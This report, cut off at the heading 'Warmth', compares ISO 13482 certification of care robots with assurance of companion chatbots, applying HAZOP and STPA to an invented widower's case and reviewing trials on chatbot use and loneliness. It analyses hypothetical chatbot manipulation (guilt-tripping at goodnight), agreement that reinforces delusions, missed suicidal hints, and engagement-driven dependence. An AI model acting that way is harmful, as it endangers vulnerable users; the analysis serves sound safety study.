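# What certification regimes for personal care robots imply for assuring conversational AI

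## Robot certification and conversational AI: the basic terms

Personal care robots fetch objects, support a person's movements or carry people, in settings other than factories and medicine. ISO 13482, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sets safety requirements for them, and testing companies certify robots against it. SGS (2026), for example, offers this certification for robots in restaurants, healthcare and elderly care. Conversational AI is software that uses a large language model to hold open-ended dialogue with people. Like the robots, it is used mostly by lay people, often at home and alone, but it has no comparable certificate.

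*What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes an imagined care home in 2036 where a humanoid robot hands "a breakable cup of coffee to a breakable resident". Robots do the carrying, while human staff still chat with the residents. A certifier of that robot would want to know how hard the arm can push if the resident leans into it, and what makes it stop. If the same resident talks to a chatbot every night, nobody certifies how strongly the chatbot may influence them. Whether anyone could, using the kinds of evidence that robot certifiers accept, depends first on what the robot standard requires, and it contains fewer fixed numbers than one might expect.

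### What ISO 13482 covers

The first edition, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), was also the first safety standard for service robots, meaning robots that do useful tasks outside industrial automation. A personal care robot is a service robot whose actions contribute directly to people's quality of life, medical uses excepted. The standard deals with three types in detail:

- mobile servant robots, which travel around and perform serving tasks such as handling objects;
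- physical assistant robots, which supplement or augment the user's own abilities, either strapped on like an exoskeleton or held like a powered walking aid;
- person carrier robots, which transport people to a destination.

ISO chose these types because they were the most commercialised at the time, according to ISO's *Robotics* (2019), a guidance document on applying the standard. Makers may also apply the standard to other personal care robots.

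The exclusions are robots that travel faster than 20 km/h, toys, flying and water-borne robots, medical devices, military and police robots, and industrial robots, which have their own standard (ISO 10218). Several of these exclusions depend on a robot's purpose rather than its hardware. The same wearable robot is a medical robot when it compensates for a patient's disability and a physical assistant robot when it helps a hospital worker lift a patient. A robot that both serves drinks and dispenses medication must meet the personal care and medical standards. Classifying by purpose is awkward for chatbots, because one chatbot can be a homework helper, a companion and an amateur therapist in a single evening, whatever purpose its maker stated.

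Machinery standards form a hierarchy from general to specific. ISO 12100, at the top, gives principles of risk assessment and risk reduction for all machines. Below it are standards that each cover one aspect of safety, such as emergency stops or control systems, across many kinds of machine. ISO 13482 is at the bottom, as a "type-C" standard, one that covers a particular kind of machine. It takes precedence where it differs from the more general standards. For risk assessment it mostly follows ISO 12100, all of whose requirements apply.

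### From hazard to handbook

The main clauses of ISO 13482 follow the order of a design project, and the robot with the cup can serve to illustrate them.

Clause 4 covers risk assessment. The maker first lists the hazards, which ISO defines as any "potential source of harm", such as hot coffee or an arm that could swing into the resident's chest. An annex lists typical hazards, but ISO warns that the list is not complete, so the maker must identify hazards afresh for each design. Particular attention must go to wrong autonomous decisions, differences in users' knowledge and physical condition, and people or pets that jump out in front of the robot. The maker must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use the maker did not intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour, such as leaning on the arm to get out of a chair. The maker then estimates the risk of each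 hazard by combining the probability of harm with its severity, so a scald once in ten years may matter more than a light bump every week.

Clause 5 sets out safety requirements, and for each hazard the maker works through the remedies in a fixed order. The first is inherently safe design, such as a light arm with rounded edges. The second is protective measures, such as a sensor that slows the arm when someone is near. The last is information for use, such as a warning in the manual. ISO ranks them this way because features of the robot itself are likely to keep working, whereas even good safeguards can fail or people can defeat them, and people may not follow instructions.

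Clause 6 applies wherever the control system provides the protection. Slowing the arm is then a safety function, meaning a function of the control system whose failure would raise risk. The maker has to show that it works reliably enough, on a graded scale of performance levels (PL) or safety integrity levels (SIL). Many safety functions are meant to bring the robot into a safe state, a condition in which it presents no impending hazard. A factory arm usually does this by stopping. ISO's guidance allows care robots more options, since a robot that moves among people can also adjust its speed or steer around them.

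Clause 7 covers verification and validation. Verification requires objective evidence that the robot meets its specified requirements, while validation requires objective evidence that it meets the requirements of a specific intended use. If the specification caps the arm's contact force, measuring that force is verification. Checking whether a resident with a tremor can take the cup without being scalded is closer to validation, and a robot could meet the force limit but still leave that resident scalded. The methods ISO lists for checking the requirements of clause 5 range from inspection and practical tests to the examination of circuit diagrams and software.

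Clause 8 of ISO 13482 covers information for use, which consists of markings, a user manual and a service manual. A consumer brochure from BSI, the British standards body, gives warnings about maximum weight as an example. The user manual must also inform users about residual risk, the risk that remains after inherently safe design and protective measures. ISO 13482 does not include residual risk in its own list of definitions, which relies on ISO 12100 for general terms, but it requires the maker to evaluate the residual risk and prove that it is acceptable.

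The standard sets no general figure for acceptable risk. The acceptable level depends on the application and the intended use, and the maker designs a method of estimation case by case. Even for collisions, ISO noted in 2014 that no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits existed. A maker who relies on numbers must validate how it measured them or, if they are borrowed, show that they are appropriate. A certificate therefore means, roughly, that the maker set its own limit on, for example, how hard the robot may bump an older person, justified it and produced evidence that the robot keeps to it. That is a lower bar than the word "certified" suggests, and it makes the comparison with chatbots fairer, since chatbots have no universal limits either.

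### Where a chatbot falls outside

The ISO standard's definition of a mobile servant robot comes close to conversational AI when it gives "handling objects or exchanging information" as examples of serving tasks. The ISO guidance likens such robots to butlers, waiters, secretaries and receptionists, and much of a receptionist's work is talking.

A chatbot on a phone still falls outside the standard because it is not a robot, which ISO defines as an actuated mechanism, programmable in two or more axes, that moves within its environment with a degree of autonomy. If a manufacturer puts the same language model in a wheeled machine that rolls up to the bedside, the machine is a mobile servant robot, and the manufacturer must identify any hazards it might present. On a plain reading, that includes hazards in what it says, although nearly all the clause headings concern matters such as batteries,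 motion and contact. The definition of a robot excludes chatbots, but the definitions of hazard and risk mention neither bodies nor machines and fit a conversation as worded.

### The revision

ISO is replacing the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 with a standard for service robots in general, in both personal and commercial use. BSI's project page, *ISO/PWI 13482*, gives three reasons for the change: the market has grown and split into many types of robot, each with its own hazards; there was little experience of real use to draw on in 2014; and some requirements took too little account of which parts robot makers could buy. The revision is meant to use what manufacturers have learned from going through certification.

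ISO's *Robotics* (2024), the draft that national bodies voted on between August and November that year, runs to 124 pages in English, compared with 79 for the first edition. It has a separate clause on wearable robots, new material on cyber security and data privacy, and a subclause of about a page on mental stress. However, according to a German summary, the draft contains no requirements for transporting people, which would exclude the person carrier robots covered by the first edition.

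In June 2026, ISO's project page, *Robotics*, still listed the new edition of ISO 13482 as a final draft in the approval phase. The testing company Intertek advertises a webinar on "EN ISO 13482:2026" in *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, but that is weak evidence that ISO has published the edition. Publication is unconfirmed as of December 2026, so the 2014 edition remains the safer reference.

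Despite the revision's wider scope, the technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee objects in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) that it deals with hazard identification and risk assessment but sets no limits, test methods or enforcement mechanisms for the complexities of human-robot collaboration. The objection seems fair for what happens between a person and a robot over months of living together. It would go too far if applied to the whole document, because the 2024 draft has a binding annex on how well safety functions must perform and another with an example of how to evaluate braking distance. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most research also concentrates on physical safety, with less on standards and on social and ethical questions. Robotics probably does not have a finished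 method for psychological harm that conversational AI could borrow.

### What conversational AI is

A large language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters, often many billions. Its input is a text in the form of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its output is a probability for every token that could come next. To write a reply, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. For a conversation x and a reply made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

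P(reply | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Because the software usually draws tokens partly at random, the same message can get a different reply tomorrow.

The parameters come from training. Developers first adjust them over an enormous body of text so that the model gives a higher probability to whichever token came next. They then train the model further on tasks and conversations, raising the probability of replies that human raters or automated graders score well. Nobody writes down what the model should reply to a widower who mentions that he has stopped taking his pills. Developers write general rules and train the model to follow them, but these rules only describe the intended behaviour, and the parameters produce the actual behaviour. An engineer therefore can't point to a line of code that makes the model tactful, as they can to the line that caps the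 speed of a robot's arm.

No one can list the inputs in advance either. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different messages of just twenty tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but the sensible ones still far outnumber the cases in any test set, and each input also includes everything the user said earlier in the conversation.

The difference between robots and conversational AI is one of degree. In its 2019 guidance, ISO described the autonomy of personal care robots as low and often limited to simple decisions, and therefore assumed that the manufacturer is fully responsible for what the robot does autonomously. The humanoids that Rachman and colleagues imagine plan their own multistep actions, so the premise about simple decisions is becoming outdated for robots too.

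### The harms at issue, and the usual tools

Chatbots can leak private data and give bad advice about money, among other harms. The comparison with care robots focuses on four psychological harms.

The most severe hazard is a suicidal crisis that the chatbot misses or makes worse. A user may state a suicidal intention or only hint at it, and the chatbot may pass over the hint, supply information about methods, or agree that things are hopeless. Reinforced delusion develops more slowly. For example, a chatbot may accept a user's belief that the neighbours are broadcasting his thoughts and elaborate on it night after night. Training can contribute to this because raters tend to like replies that agree with them.

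Emotional dependence means needing a chatbot so much that it crowds out sleep or other people, or that a change in the service feels like a bereavement. It is mainly a concern with companion chatbots, which are conversational AI designed or used for an ongoing personal relationship. It may develop without any single reply being objectionable. Manipulation means steering someone's beliefs or choices by getting around their judgement, for example by making the user feel guilty each time they try to say goodnight. People disagree about where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, so it is hard to write a requirement that anyone could verify.

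A tester can check in a single exchange whether a conversational AI misses a user's crisis, at least when the user is explicit about it, but dependence only shows over weeks. ISO 13482 provides a basis for addressing such gradual harm because it requires makers to protect the user during "continuous use" of the robot, as far as is reasonably practicable.

Chatbot developers rely on three main tools for assurance. In red-teaming, testers try to make the system behave harmfully. In evaluations, testers give the model a set of prompts or simulated conversations and score its replies. A system card is the developer's published report on a model's tests and safeguards. The developer largely decides which tests to include in the card and what result is good enough for release.

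## Hazard analysis before anything is tested

Red-teaming and evaluations both need a working model. A robot maker who follows ISO 13482 starts earlier, with a written analysis of what could go wrong. Chatbot developers may do something similar in private, but they publish little of it. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) observed that the companies building the most capable models had all published safety frameworks, but none described in detail a structured way of identifying and analysing hazards.

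An invented case shows what such an analysis would involve. A company sells a companion chatbot for adults. One of its users is a retired man who has lived alone since his wife died. He opens the app at about ten every night and talks for an hour. The chatbot remembers earlier conversations, and the app sends him a notification if he hasn't opened it by eleven.

### The steps that ISO requires

**Limits of use.** Risk assessment under ISO 12100 begins with what the machine is for, who will use it and under what conditions. ISO's 2019 guidance adds that the manufacturer of a robot with alterable software specifies the limits of use, and that anyone who alters the software beyond those limits conducts a new risk assessment. This would matter for companion apps, which often run on a general-purpose model that another company trained. If the same rule applied, a company that turned a general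 assistant into a companion, outside the limits its developer had set, would have to conduct its own risk assessment.

In the invented case, the amount of use is the difficult limit to define. The company may never have decided whether an hour a night for a year is intended use or foreseeable misuse, and it may regard that much use as a commercial success.

**Hazard identification.** Besides the typical hazards in Annex A of ISO 13482, which ISO derived from the general lists in ISO 12100, the maker must give particular consideration to eight matters:

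- a) uncertain autonomous decisions, and the hazards that wrong ones create;
- b) differences in the knowledge, experience and physical condition of users and others nearby;
- c) movements of the robot that are normal but unexpected;
- d) unexpected movements of people, animals and other things the robot must not harm;
- e) unintended movements of the robot;
- f) unexpected travel surfaces and environmental conditions;
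- g) uncertainty about the objects that a servant robot handles;
- h) fit with the human body and its variations.

Uncertain autonomous decisions come first on the list, though ISO does not say that the order is a ranking. For a chatbot, that item covers nearly everything, because it composes every reply without human intervention. Item c also applies, but more loosely. The equivalent of a normal but unexpected movement might be a reply in an unfamiliar tone after a software update. Item b mentions users' physical condition but not their mental condition, so a company that followed it to the letter would overlook the widower's grief.

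In ISO 12100, a hazard can lead to harm through a hazardous situation, in which someone is exposed to the hazard. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) uses this chain to analyse commands to robots. In the widower's case, the hazard is a chatbot that is always available and agreeable, the hazardous situation is that he is lonely and talks to it every night, and the harm might be lost sleep or lost friends.

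The 2024 ISO draft sets how well a robot's control system must perform by considering whether the person could avoid the harm, as well as its severity and probability. Someone can often step out of the way of a slow robot arm. The widower may find it hard to close the app, even though he is free to do so at any time, because that difficulty is part of being dependent on it. An analyst who rated avoidance as easy would therefore be assuming that he isn't dependent, which is the hazard being assessed.

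Estimating the probability of psychological harm would require research on people, which may not be available when the analysis starts. Robot analysts face the same problem. In *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, Guiochet (2016) notes that likelihoods are usually too complex or impossible to obtain at this stage, and the method's standard table rates only the severity of the worst case.

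The last step is evaluation, in which the maker decides which risks are acceptable, reduces the others and assesses what remains. For a robot's touch, studies of pain tolerance help the maker judge what is acceptable. The chatbot company would have to decide how much contact with other people a user may lose in exchange for comfort, and it has no comparable scale.

### How robot standards treat the mind

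The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 has a clause of about a page on "stress, posture and usage". The 2024 draft puts physical stress and mental stress under separate headings. ISO sells both documents, and the free samples end before these clauses, so published descriptions are the main public guide to them.

Descriptions of the 2014 edition suggest that it contains little on ethical or psychological hazards. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard's hazards as safety hazards, not ethical ones. According to *Who Owns the Robot?* (Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues, 2025), the standard does not appear to address psychological and emotional safety. Obi and colleagues link a psychological category of hazard to the standard, but they cite clause 5.4, which is about starting and restarting the robot. They also say that they adapted their categories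 and took only inspiration from the standard, so the category is weak evidence of what ISO requires.

Even the draft's new heading seems narrow. "Mental stress" naturally describes what a person feels near a confusing or frightening machine. The widower feels no such stress, and he looks forward to ten o'clock all day. A clause on mental stress could cover a chatbot whose replies upset him, but it would have to be read broadly to cover dependence, or a delusion he finds exciting.

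BS 8611, a 2016 British guide to the ethical design of robots, comes closer. As Winfield and colleagues describe it, the guide lists 20 ethical hazards and risks, grouped as societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. The societal ones include deception, addiction and anthropomorphisation (treating a machine as if it were human). Winfield and colleagues' example of deception is a user who comes to believe that a robot cares for them, which can happen without the robot saying anything false. BS 8611 also suggests how to mitigate each risk and how to verify or validate the mitigation, but it is guidance, not a code of practice.

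In *X-HAZOP*, Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2025) criticize existing standards for listing ethical hazards without describing a process for finding them. A company can't tell from such a list which of the hazards its own product has. Safety engineering has processes for finding physical hazards, and two of them suit conversation fairly well.

### HAZOP: one exchange at a time

Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, for process plants. A team combines each parameter of a design, such as temperature or flow, with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "late", which help the team imagine what could go wrong. "More" with "temperature" gives "too hot", and the team then works out what could cause this, what would follow and which safeguards exist.

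Guiochet's HAZOP-UML adapts the technique to robots that work with people, using UML, a standard notation for drawing software designs. The analyst examines the conditions a task depends on and the messages that pass between person and robot, such as a push on a handle or a spoken word, instead of temperatures. One of the robots was a motorised walker that helps patients stand up. When the analyst combines the condition "the robot is in front of the patient" with "no", the result is a scenario in which the patient tries to stand while the walker is out of position, and may fall.

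A conversation is already a series of messages, so the company could apply the guide words to the widower's evening directly.

| What he writes, and the intended reply | Guide word | Deviation | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| He hints that he sees no point in going on; the chatbot asks him about it | No | The reply passes over the hint | Missed suicidal crisis |
| The same | Late | The question comes after he has gone offline | Missed suicidal crisis |
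| He suspects the neighbours of spying; the chatbot listens without endorsing the idea | More | The reply agrees and supplies further reasons | Reinforced delusion |
| His sister has invited him to dinner; the chatbot encourages him to go | Less | The reply mentions the dinner and moves on | Dependence |
| He says goodnight; the chatbot says goodnight | More | The reply adds that it will be lonely without him | Manipulation |
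| The same | Late | Two more questions come first | Lost sleep |

Each row of the table gives a tester a message to send and a fault to look for, but a chatbot can cause harm without any of these faults. Suppose that for forty nights it greets the user warmly, listens, encourages him to visit his sister and says goodnight promptly. By the end, he has turned down four dinner invitations because an evening with the chatbot is easier. The table has no row for this harm because every message was what the company intended.

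An analyst could still catch it by choosing another parameter, such as hours of use per week, and applying the guide word "more". This only works well if someone has stated how much use the company intends, because otherwise the analyst has nothing to compare forty nights with. Guiochet reports a similar case, in which an analyst studying a factory robot did not use the guide word "message sent less often than intended" because the design diagrams set no constraint on frequency.

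The evidence that HAZOP-UML works on robots is encouraging but thin. Guiochet's laboratory applied it to the walker and two mobile factory robots with arms. One trained analyst worked on each robot, a colleague revised the analysis, and robotics and domain experts then checked the lists of hazards. Each study took less than half a month of one person's work and produced between 16 and 28 hazards. For the walker, an earlier workshop of a safety analyst and robotics experts had found six of the 16. HAZOP-UML found those six and ten more, including frequent false alarms. (A chatbot could have the same fault if it answered every sad remark with a helpline number, until the user stopped making sad remarks.)

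The method's own developers made that comparison, and it covers only one robot. Analysts' results also differed a great deal. For two robots that Guiochet considers about equally complex, one analyst found a meaningful interpretation for 589 of 1,397 possible message deviations, and another for 87 of 2,196. Differences between the designs may explain some of this, but a certifier should probably expect two analysts examining the same chatbot to produce different lists.

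Menon and colleagues' ethical version of HAZOP changes what the guide words refer to, so that "more", for example, means more than the user expects rather than more than the designer intended. This suits psychological hazards, which often come from a mistaken belief about a machine that is working properly. Menon and colleagues tried the method in two workshops, one with five university researchers and one with 13 pupils aged 13 to 17. Both groups considered a humanoid robot that reminds its user to take medication, offers a video call when the user seems lonely, and coaches stretching exercises.

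The hazards they identified included users wrongly believing that the robot is monitoring them, starting to trust it with wider medical matters, and coming to prefer it to other people. So people using guide words can find dependence. It is less clear whether they needed the guide words, since no comparison group worked without them. The participants were also researchers and schoolchildren, not the frail users that such robots are mainly for. According to Stories and Computing, a website about the method, it also applies to AI without a body. But the method would have its own trouble with the widower, because after forty nights he expects warmth at ten o'clock and gets it, so his experience never departs from his expectations.

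### STPA: the loop around the conversation

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is based on the idea that accidents often arise from interactions between parts that each work as designed. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) outlines the method's four steps, which the chatbot company could carry out as follows.

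1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. The losses here might be the user's life, his grip on reality, his ties to other people and his control over his own choices.
2. Draw the controllers in the system, the actions each can take and the feedback each receives. The chatbot acts on the widower through replies, the app through notifications, and the company through training and settings. The chatbot receives his messages, while the company receives usage figures and ratings.
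3. Look for unsafe control actions. An action can be missing when someone needs it, present when it does harm, mistimed, or of the wrong duration.
4. Work out why a controller would act that way. Missing or misleading feedback is a common reason.

Step 3 reproduces much of the HAZOP table. Failing to ask about suicide is a missing action, and the slow goodnight is a mistimed one. Step 3 also adds actions outside the conversation, such as the eleven o'clock notification that prompts the user to return on the one evening he is out with friends. Another category, actions that go on too long, fits forty nights of companionship with no fault on any single night.

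Step 4 covers how the harm could build up unnoticed. The chatbot receives only what the widower types, and he has little reason to mention the dinners he turned down. The company sees that he returns every night, stays an hour and gives high ratings, so he counts among its most satisfied customers. If the company uses those figures to adjust replies and notifications, long sessions lead to changes that make sessions longer. Neither the chatbot nor the company gets feedback that would distinguish a user who benefits from one who is withdrawing from other people. Occasionally asking him about his sleep and his friends would supply some of it.

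An analyst using STPA can therefore find the slow harm that a message-by-message HAZOP misses, because STPA covers the whole loop. But if the company had listed only death and injury in step 1, no later step would have led the analyst to the sister's dinners. STPA also doesn't show how likely the harm is, or whether forty nights of conversation would isolate this man or console him.

Guiochet objects that STPA treats users as controllers, which is unclear when describing human-robot interaction, and that it does not model scenarios of use. The first objection seems weaker for a chatbot, because the user starts, steers and ends the conversation. The second is a good reason to use both methods.

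*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) analyses the hazards of a two-armed robot that holds patients with weak upper bodies in position for a breast X-ray. It uses a relative of HAZOP to look for technical and procedural deviations, and STPA to look for unsafe actions in the interaction between people and robot. Many of the hazards came from premature or mistimed actions and from people or machines misreading the state of the system, rather than from broken components. That result should hold for chatbots too, since they have few components that break. However, the robot follows a fixed workflow with checks along the way, so "premature" has a definite meaning, while in an open conversation the analyst has to decide what counts as too early.

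Researchers have also applied STPA to AI systems without bodies. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapted it into a guideline for AI, with added attention to opaque models, uncertain capabilities and complex outputs. The paper reported that the method can reveal sources of harm in development and operation. Mylius applied STPA to a published scenario about controlling an AI system that might not cooperate, and found that it can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss.

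*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) examined safety tools that use a language model. The hazards it identified were in the software around the model, and included unlogged model calls and two documents produced by different model versions without any notice of the difference. A companion app has the same kind of software around its model. If the company replaced the model overnight, for example, the widower might find his companion's character changed, even though both models had passed their tests.

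It is unclear whether ordinary product teams would use these methods well. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) reports interviews with machine-learning practitioners about STPA and about failure mode and effects analysis, which starts from the ways each component can fail. The interviewers introduced each technique in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for one and a new surgical technique for the other, and discussed it for ten. Participants then talked through how they would apply it to a system they had assessed before. Such interviews can show where practitioners expect to get stuck, but not that they would find more hazards. The five-minute introductions were also much shorter than the few days of training that engineers received in HAZOP-UML.

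### A hazard matrix for robots run by language models

Obi and colleagues automate part of the analysis. Their system, SafeGate, checks each spoken or written command before a robot carries it out. A language model looks for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards at each of three levels: the task, the surroundings and the person being served. Psychological hazards include fear, intimidation, loss of dignity and invasion of privacy. SafeGate then uses fixed rules to authorise the command, reject it or ask the user a question.

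On a benchmark of 230 tasks, SafeGate authorised none of the 100 unsafe commands and 77 of the 83 safe ones. The language model GPT-4o, judging the same commands by itself, also authorised none of the unsafe commands, but only 43 of the safe ones. Two systems that check commands against constraints authorised 26 and 39 of the unsafe commands. SafeGate asked in only 28% of the cases where a command was ambiguous and the right response was to ask, compared with 91% for GPT-4o alone. The results do not separate psychological hazards from the rest, so they give little evidence of how well the matrix detects them.

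The most useful idea for chatbots is to flag whatever is unknown about the user instead of assuming it is safe. The company does not know whether the widower has anyone else to talk to, and an analyst filling in the matrix would have to write that down. But SafeGate judges one command at a time, so it would pass forty individually harmless evenings unless the user's profile recorded them.

### What users and carers name as hazards

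All these methods depend on who takes part. Axelsson and colleagues asked 22 people about robots that coach users in mental wellbeing: six visitors to a science festival, 12 attendees of a conference for women in computer science and four academics in the history and philosophy of science. The participants raised emotional and psychological safety more than physical safety. One said that a user's affection "won't be returned". Another described the disappointment of having to explain yourself again to a robot that had offered support. The widower would take this to mean that his companion no longer knew him, though an engineer might record it as a memory fault.

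The participants' form asked explicitly about emotional matters, which prompted some of these answers. But it also asked about physical safety, and people still had more to say about attachment. A larger weakness is that they had only watched a video or tried one short exercise, which reveals little about months of use.

Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, spoke to 23 people at a nursing home, including residents, carers, therapists and relatives, about a robot that would remind residents of therapy sessions and walk them there. Safety, trust, privacy and autonomy came up, but so did calmness, which Zhong and Schmiedel consider under-researched. A chatbot company might overlook calmness too, especially if it measures success by engagement.

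Different groups can also disagree about what the hazard is. Zhong and Schmiedel describe a study by Kim and colleagues in which caregivers and medical staff considered a camera that detects falls in an older person's bathroom. Medical staff worried about dignity and wanted to respect a request to stop filming, while caregivers thought they needed to observe the person to do their job. A companion chatbot raises a similar dispute if the widower hints at suicide. He may see a message to his sister as a betrayal, while she may think the company has a duty to send it. Analysts who consulted only one of them would probably list only one hazard, either telling the sister or failing to tell her.

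### Lists that stay incomplete

No one can foresee everything a chatbot will say, so a hazard analysis of one cannot be complete. The same is true of robots, for which ISO's own list of hazards is incomplete, but care robots have still been certified. Guiochet accepts that no single technique finds every hazard, but argues from experience on three projects that the guide words are sufficient for the major ones.

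This reply shows that a complete list is too much to demand, but not that the two lists are equally incomplete. Robots mostly injure people in a few ways, such as hitting them, trapping them or making them fall, and an unforeseen situation usually ends in one of these. A limit on the arm's force therefore gives some protection even in collisions that nobody imagined. The harms from chatbots also fall into a few kinds, but the routes to them are endless, and no single limit blocks them all. A filter that catches explicit talk of suicide would miss a man who cheerfully mentions that he has found a new home for his dog, which can be a warning sign.

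When SafeGate's language model detects a danger that matches none of the prepared templates, the system withholds authorisation and prompts the user to create a new one. This may be workable for someone setting up a household robot, but hardly for a distressed person talking to a conversational AI. It also fails when the model does not detect the danger.

A gap in the hazard list is therefore likely to matter more for a chatbot than for a robot, which is a reason to organise the analysis around harms and feedback loops instead of individual sentences, and to reopen it whenever someone discovers a new route to harm. ISO requires a fresh analysis for each design, so a chatbot company that treated each new model as a new design would have to repeat the work several times a year. Guiochet's analysts needed half a month, which suggests that the effort involved is not a good reason to skip it.

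## Experiments on people and the search for limits of harm

A hazard analysis can reveal that a robot arm might press on someone's chest, or that nightly conversations with a chatbot might keep a widower from his friends, but not how much pressure or conversation is too much. Setting those limits requires measuring the effects on people. Researchers did this for pressure on the body years ago, and since 2025 psychologists and AI developers have run experiments on chatbot use with well over 10,000 participants. None of the chatbot experiments has produced a limit that a certifier could use, but together they show what information is still needed to set one.

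### Where the numbers for robots come from

The best-known limits for contact between robots and people are based on a study at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed a device against volunteers and recorded the force and pressure at which pain began. Some parts of the body are more sensitive than others, so they derived separate limits for each body area. ISO published the limits in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2, ISO's standard for industrial robot systems, appears to have incorporated the specification's material on shared workspaces.

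The study left out children and older people. That matters little in a factory, but a care robot may bump into a toddler or a frail ninety-year-old. When ISO published ISO 13482 in 2014, it acknowledged that no recognised pain or injury limits existed and said only that future editions might include more complete figures for children, elderly people and pregnant women. The standard covers robots for users of any age or capability, so a maker who applies the factory limits to a care robot has to argue that they suit people the study did not include.

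Even so, pain limits are convenient because once they exist, an instrument can check whether a robot stays below them, and nobody has to feel the pain again. ISO's 2020 guide to testing care robots replaces people with dummies where possible and includes a measurement on surrogate skin.

### What a usable limit needs

Pressure on the skin has five properties that make a limit possible.

- **A measurable dose.** A gauge gives the force in newtons, whoever built the robot.
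- **A measurable effect.** The volunteer can say when pressure turns into pain.
- **A stable relation between them.** More force hurts more, and the same force will hurt about as much next month.
- **A short delay.** Pain starts within seconds, so its cause is not in doubt.
- **Known variation between people.** Testing enough volunteers shows how far the sensitive ones differ from the rest.

Given all five, setting a limit is simple. Let F(D) be the share of people in whom the effect has begun at dose D. The certifier chooses an acceptable share, α, and the limit is the largest dose for which F(D) ≤ α. Choosing α is a value judgement, but F can be measured. For chatbots, even the choice of D is unclear. Based on the trials, it could be time, warmth or flattery.

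### Time of use

Apps record how long people use them, so time is the easiest dose to measure. The largest body of data on it comes from a trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each pairing one version of the chatbot (text, neutral voice or emotionally engaging voice) with one kind of conversation (personal, non-personal or free choice).

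People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, socialised less and scored higher for emotional dependence and problematic use. The regression coefficients on daily time, adjusted for each person's starting level, were 0.03 for loneliness (on a scale from 1 to 4), −0.05 for socialising (0 to 5), 0.10 for emotional dependence (1 to 5) and 0.04 for problematic use.

This result does not establish the relation between dose and harm that a limit requires, because Fang and colleagues randomised the chatbot and the topic but let participants choose how long to talk. People who felt lonelier during the study may well have talked for longer. Loneliness fell slightly on average over the four weeks, and so did socialising, but no group went without a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes.

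The trial randomised whether people typed or used a voice, and what type of conversation they had. Both had small and mixed effects. For the same time of use, people with either voice were slightly less lonely than people who typed (coefficients of −0.04 for the neutral voice and −0.03 for the engaging one) and less dependent (−0.07 and −0.11). These advantages faded among people who talked for longer. People assigned personal conversations were slightly lonelier than people who chose their own topics (0.03) but less dependent (−0.06). Adjusting for time also makes the voice results harder to interpret, because the voices led people to talk longer. People spent 5.56 minutes a day with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one, against 4.35 with text.

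Participants also spent little time with the chatbot, averaging 5.32 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28. The widower's hour a night is more than twice that highest average, so any limit set for him would be an extrapolation.

Two other trials did randomise whether people used AI. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. They found no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. People with a stronger desire for company tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported a larger impact on their relationships, whether good or bad.

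*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. That counts against the idea that companion chatbots are inherently addictive. The lack of an effect on loneliness is weaker evidence, because a simple comparison of two groups of about 90 people reliably detects only differences of at least about 0.4 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread between people). Most of the effects in the larger trials are half that size or less.

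Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and blocked the services through a browser extension. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. The two-week group also met people in person more often (0.18) and felt better supported (0.10), but there was no significant effect on emotional state or broader well-being. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so companionship can't explain much of these effects. Some said they had started asking family or colleagues questions they would normally have asked an AI.

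The amount of daily use made practically no difference to the effect of stopping on loneliness (a coefficient of 0.002). If daily minutes were the dose, the heaviest users should have gained most. People with older accounts did gain more (−0.11), perhaps because AI had become a bigger part of their routines over the years. But nobody randomised the age of the accounts, and early adopters probably differ from other people in many ways.

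The trial has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness, and 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey compared with 74% of the other. The finding on daily minutes also relies on people's own estimates. Still, it counts against a limit based on time alone. Such a limit would also treat an hour of asking for recipes the same as an hour in which the chatbot confirms a user's suspicion that the neighbours are spying on them.

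### Warmth

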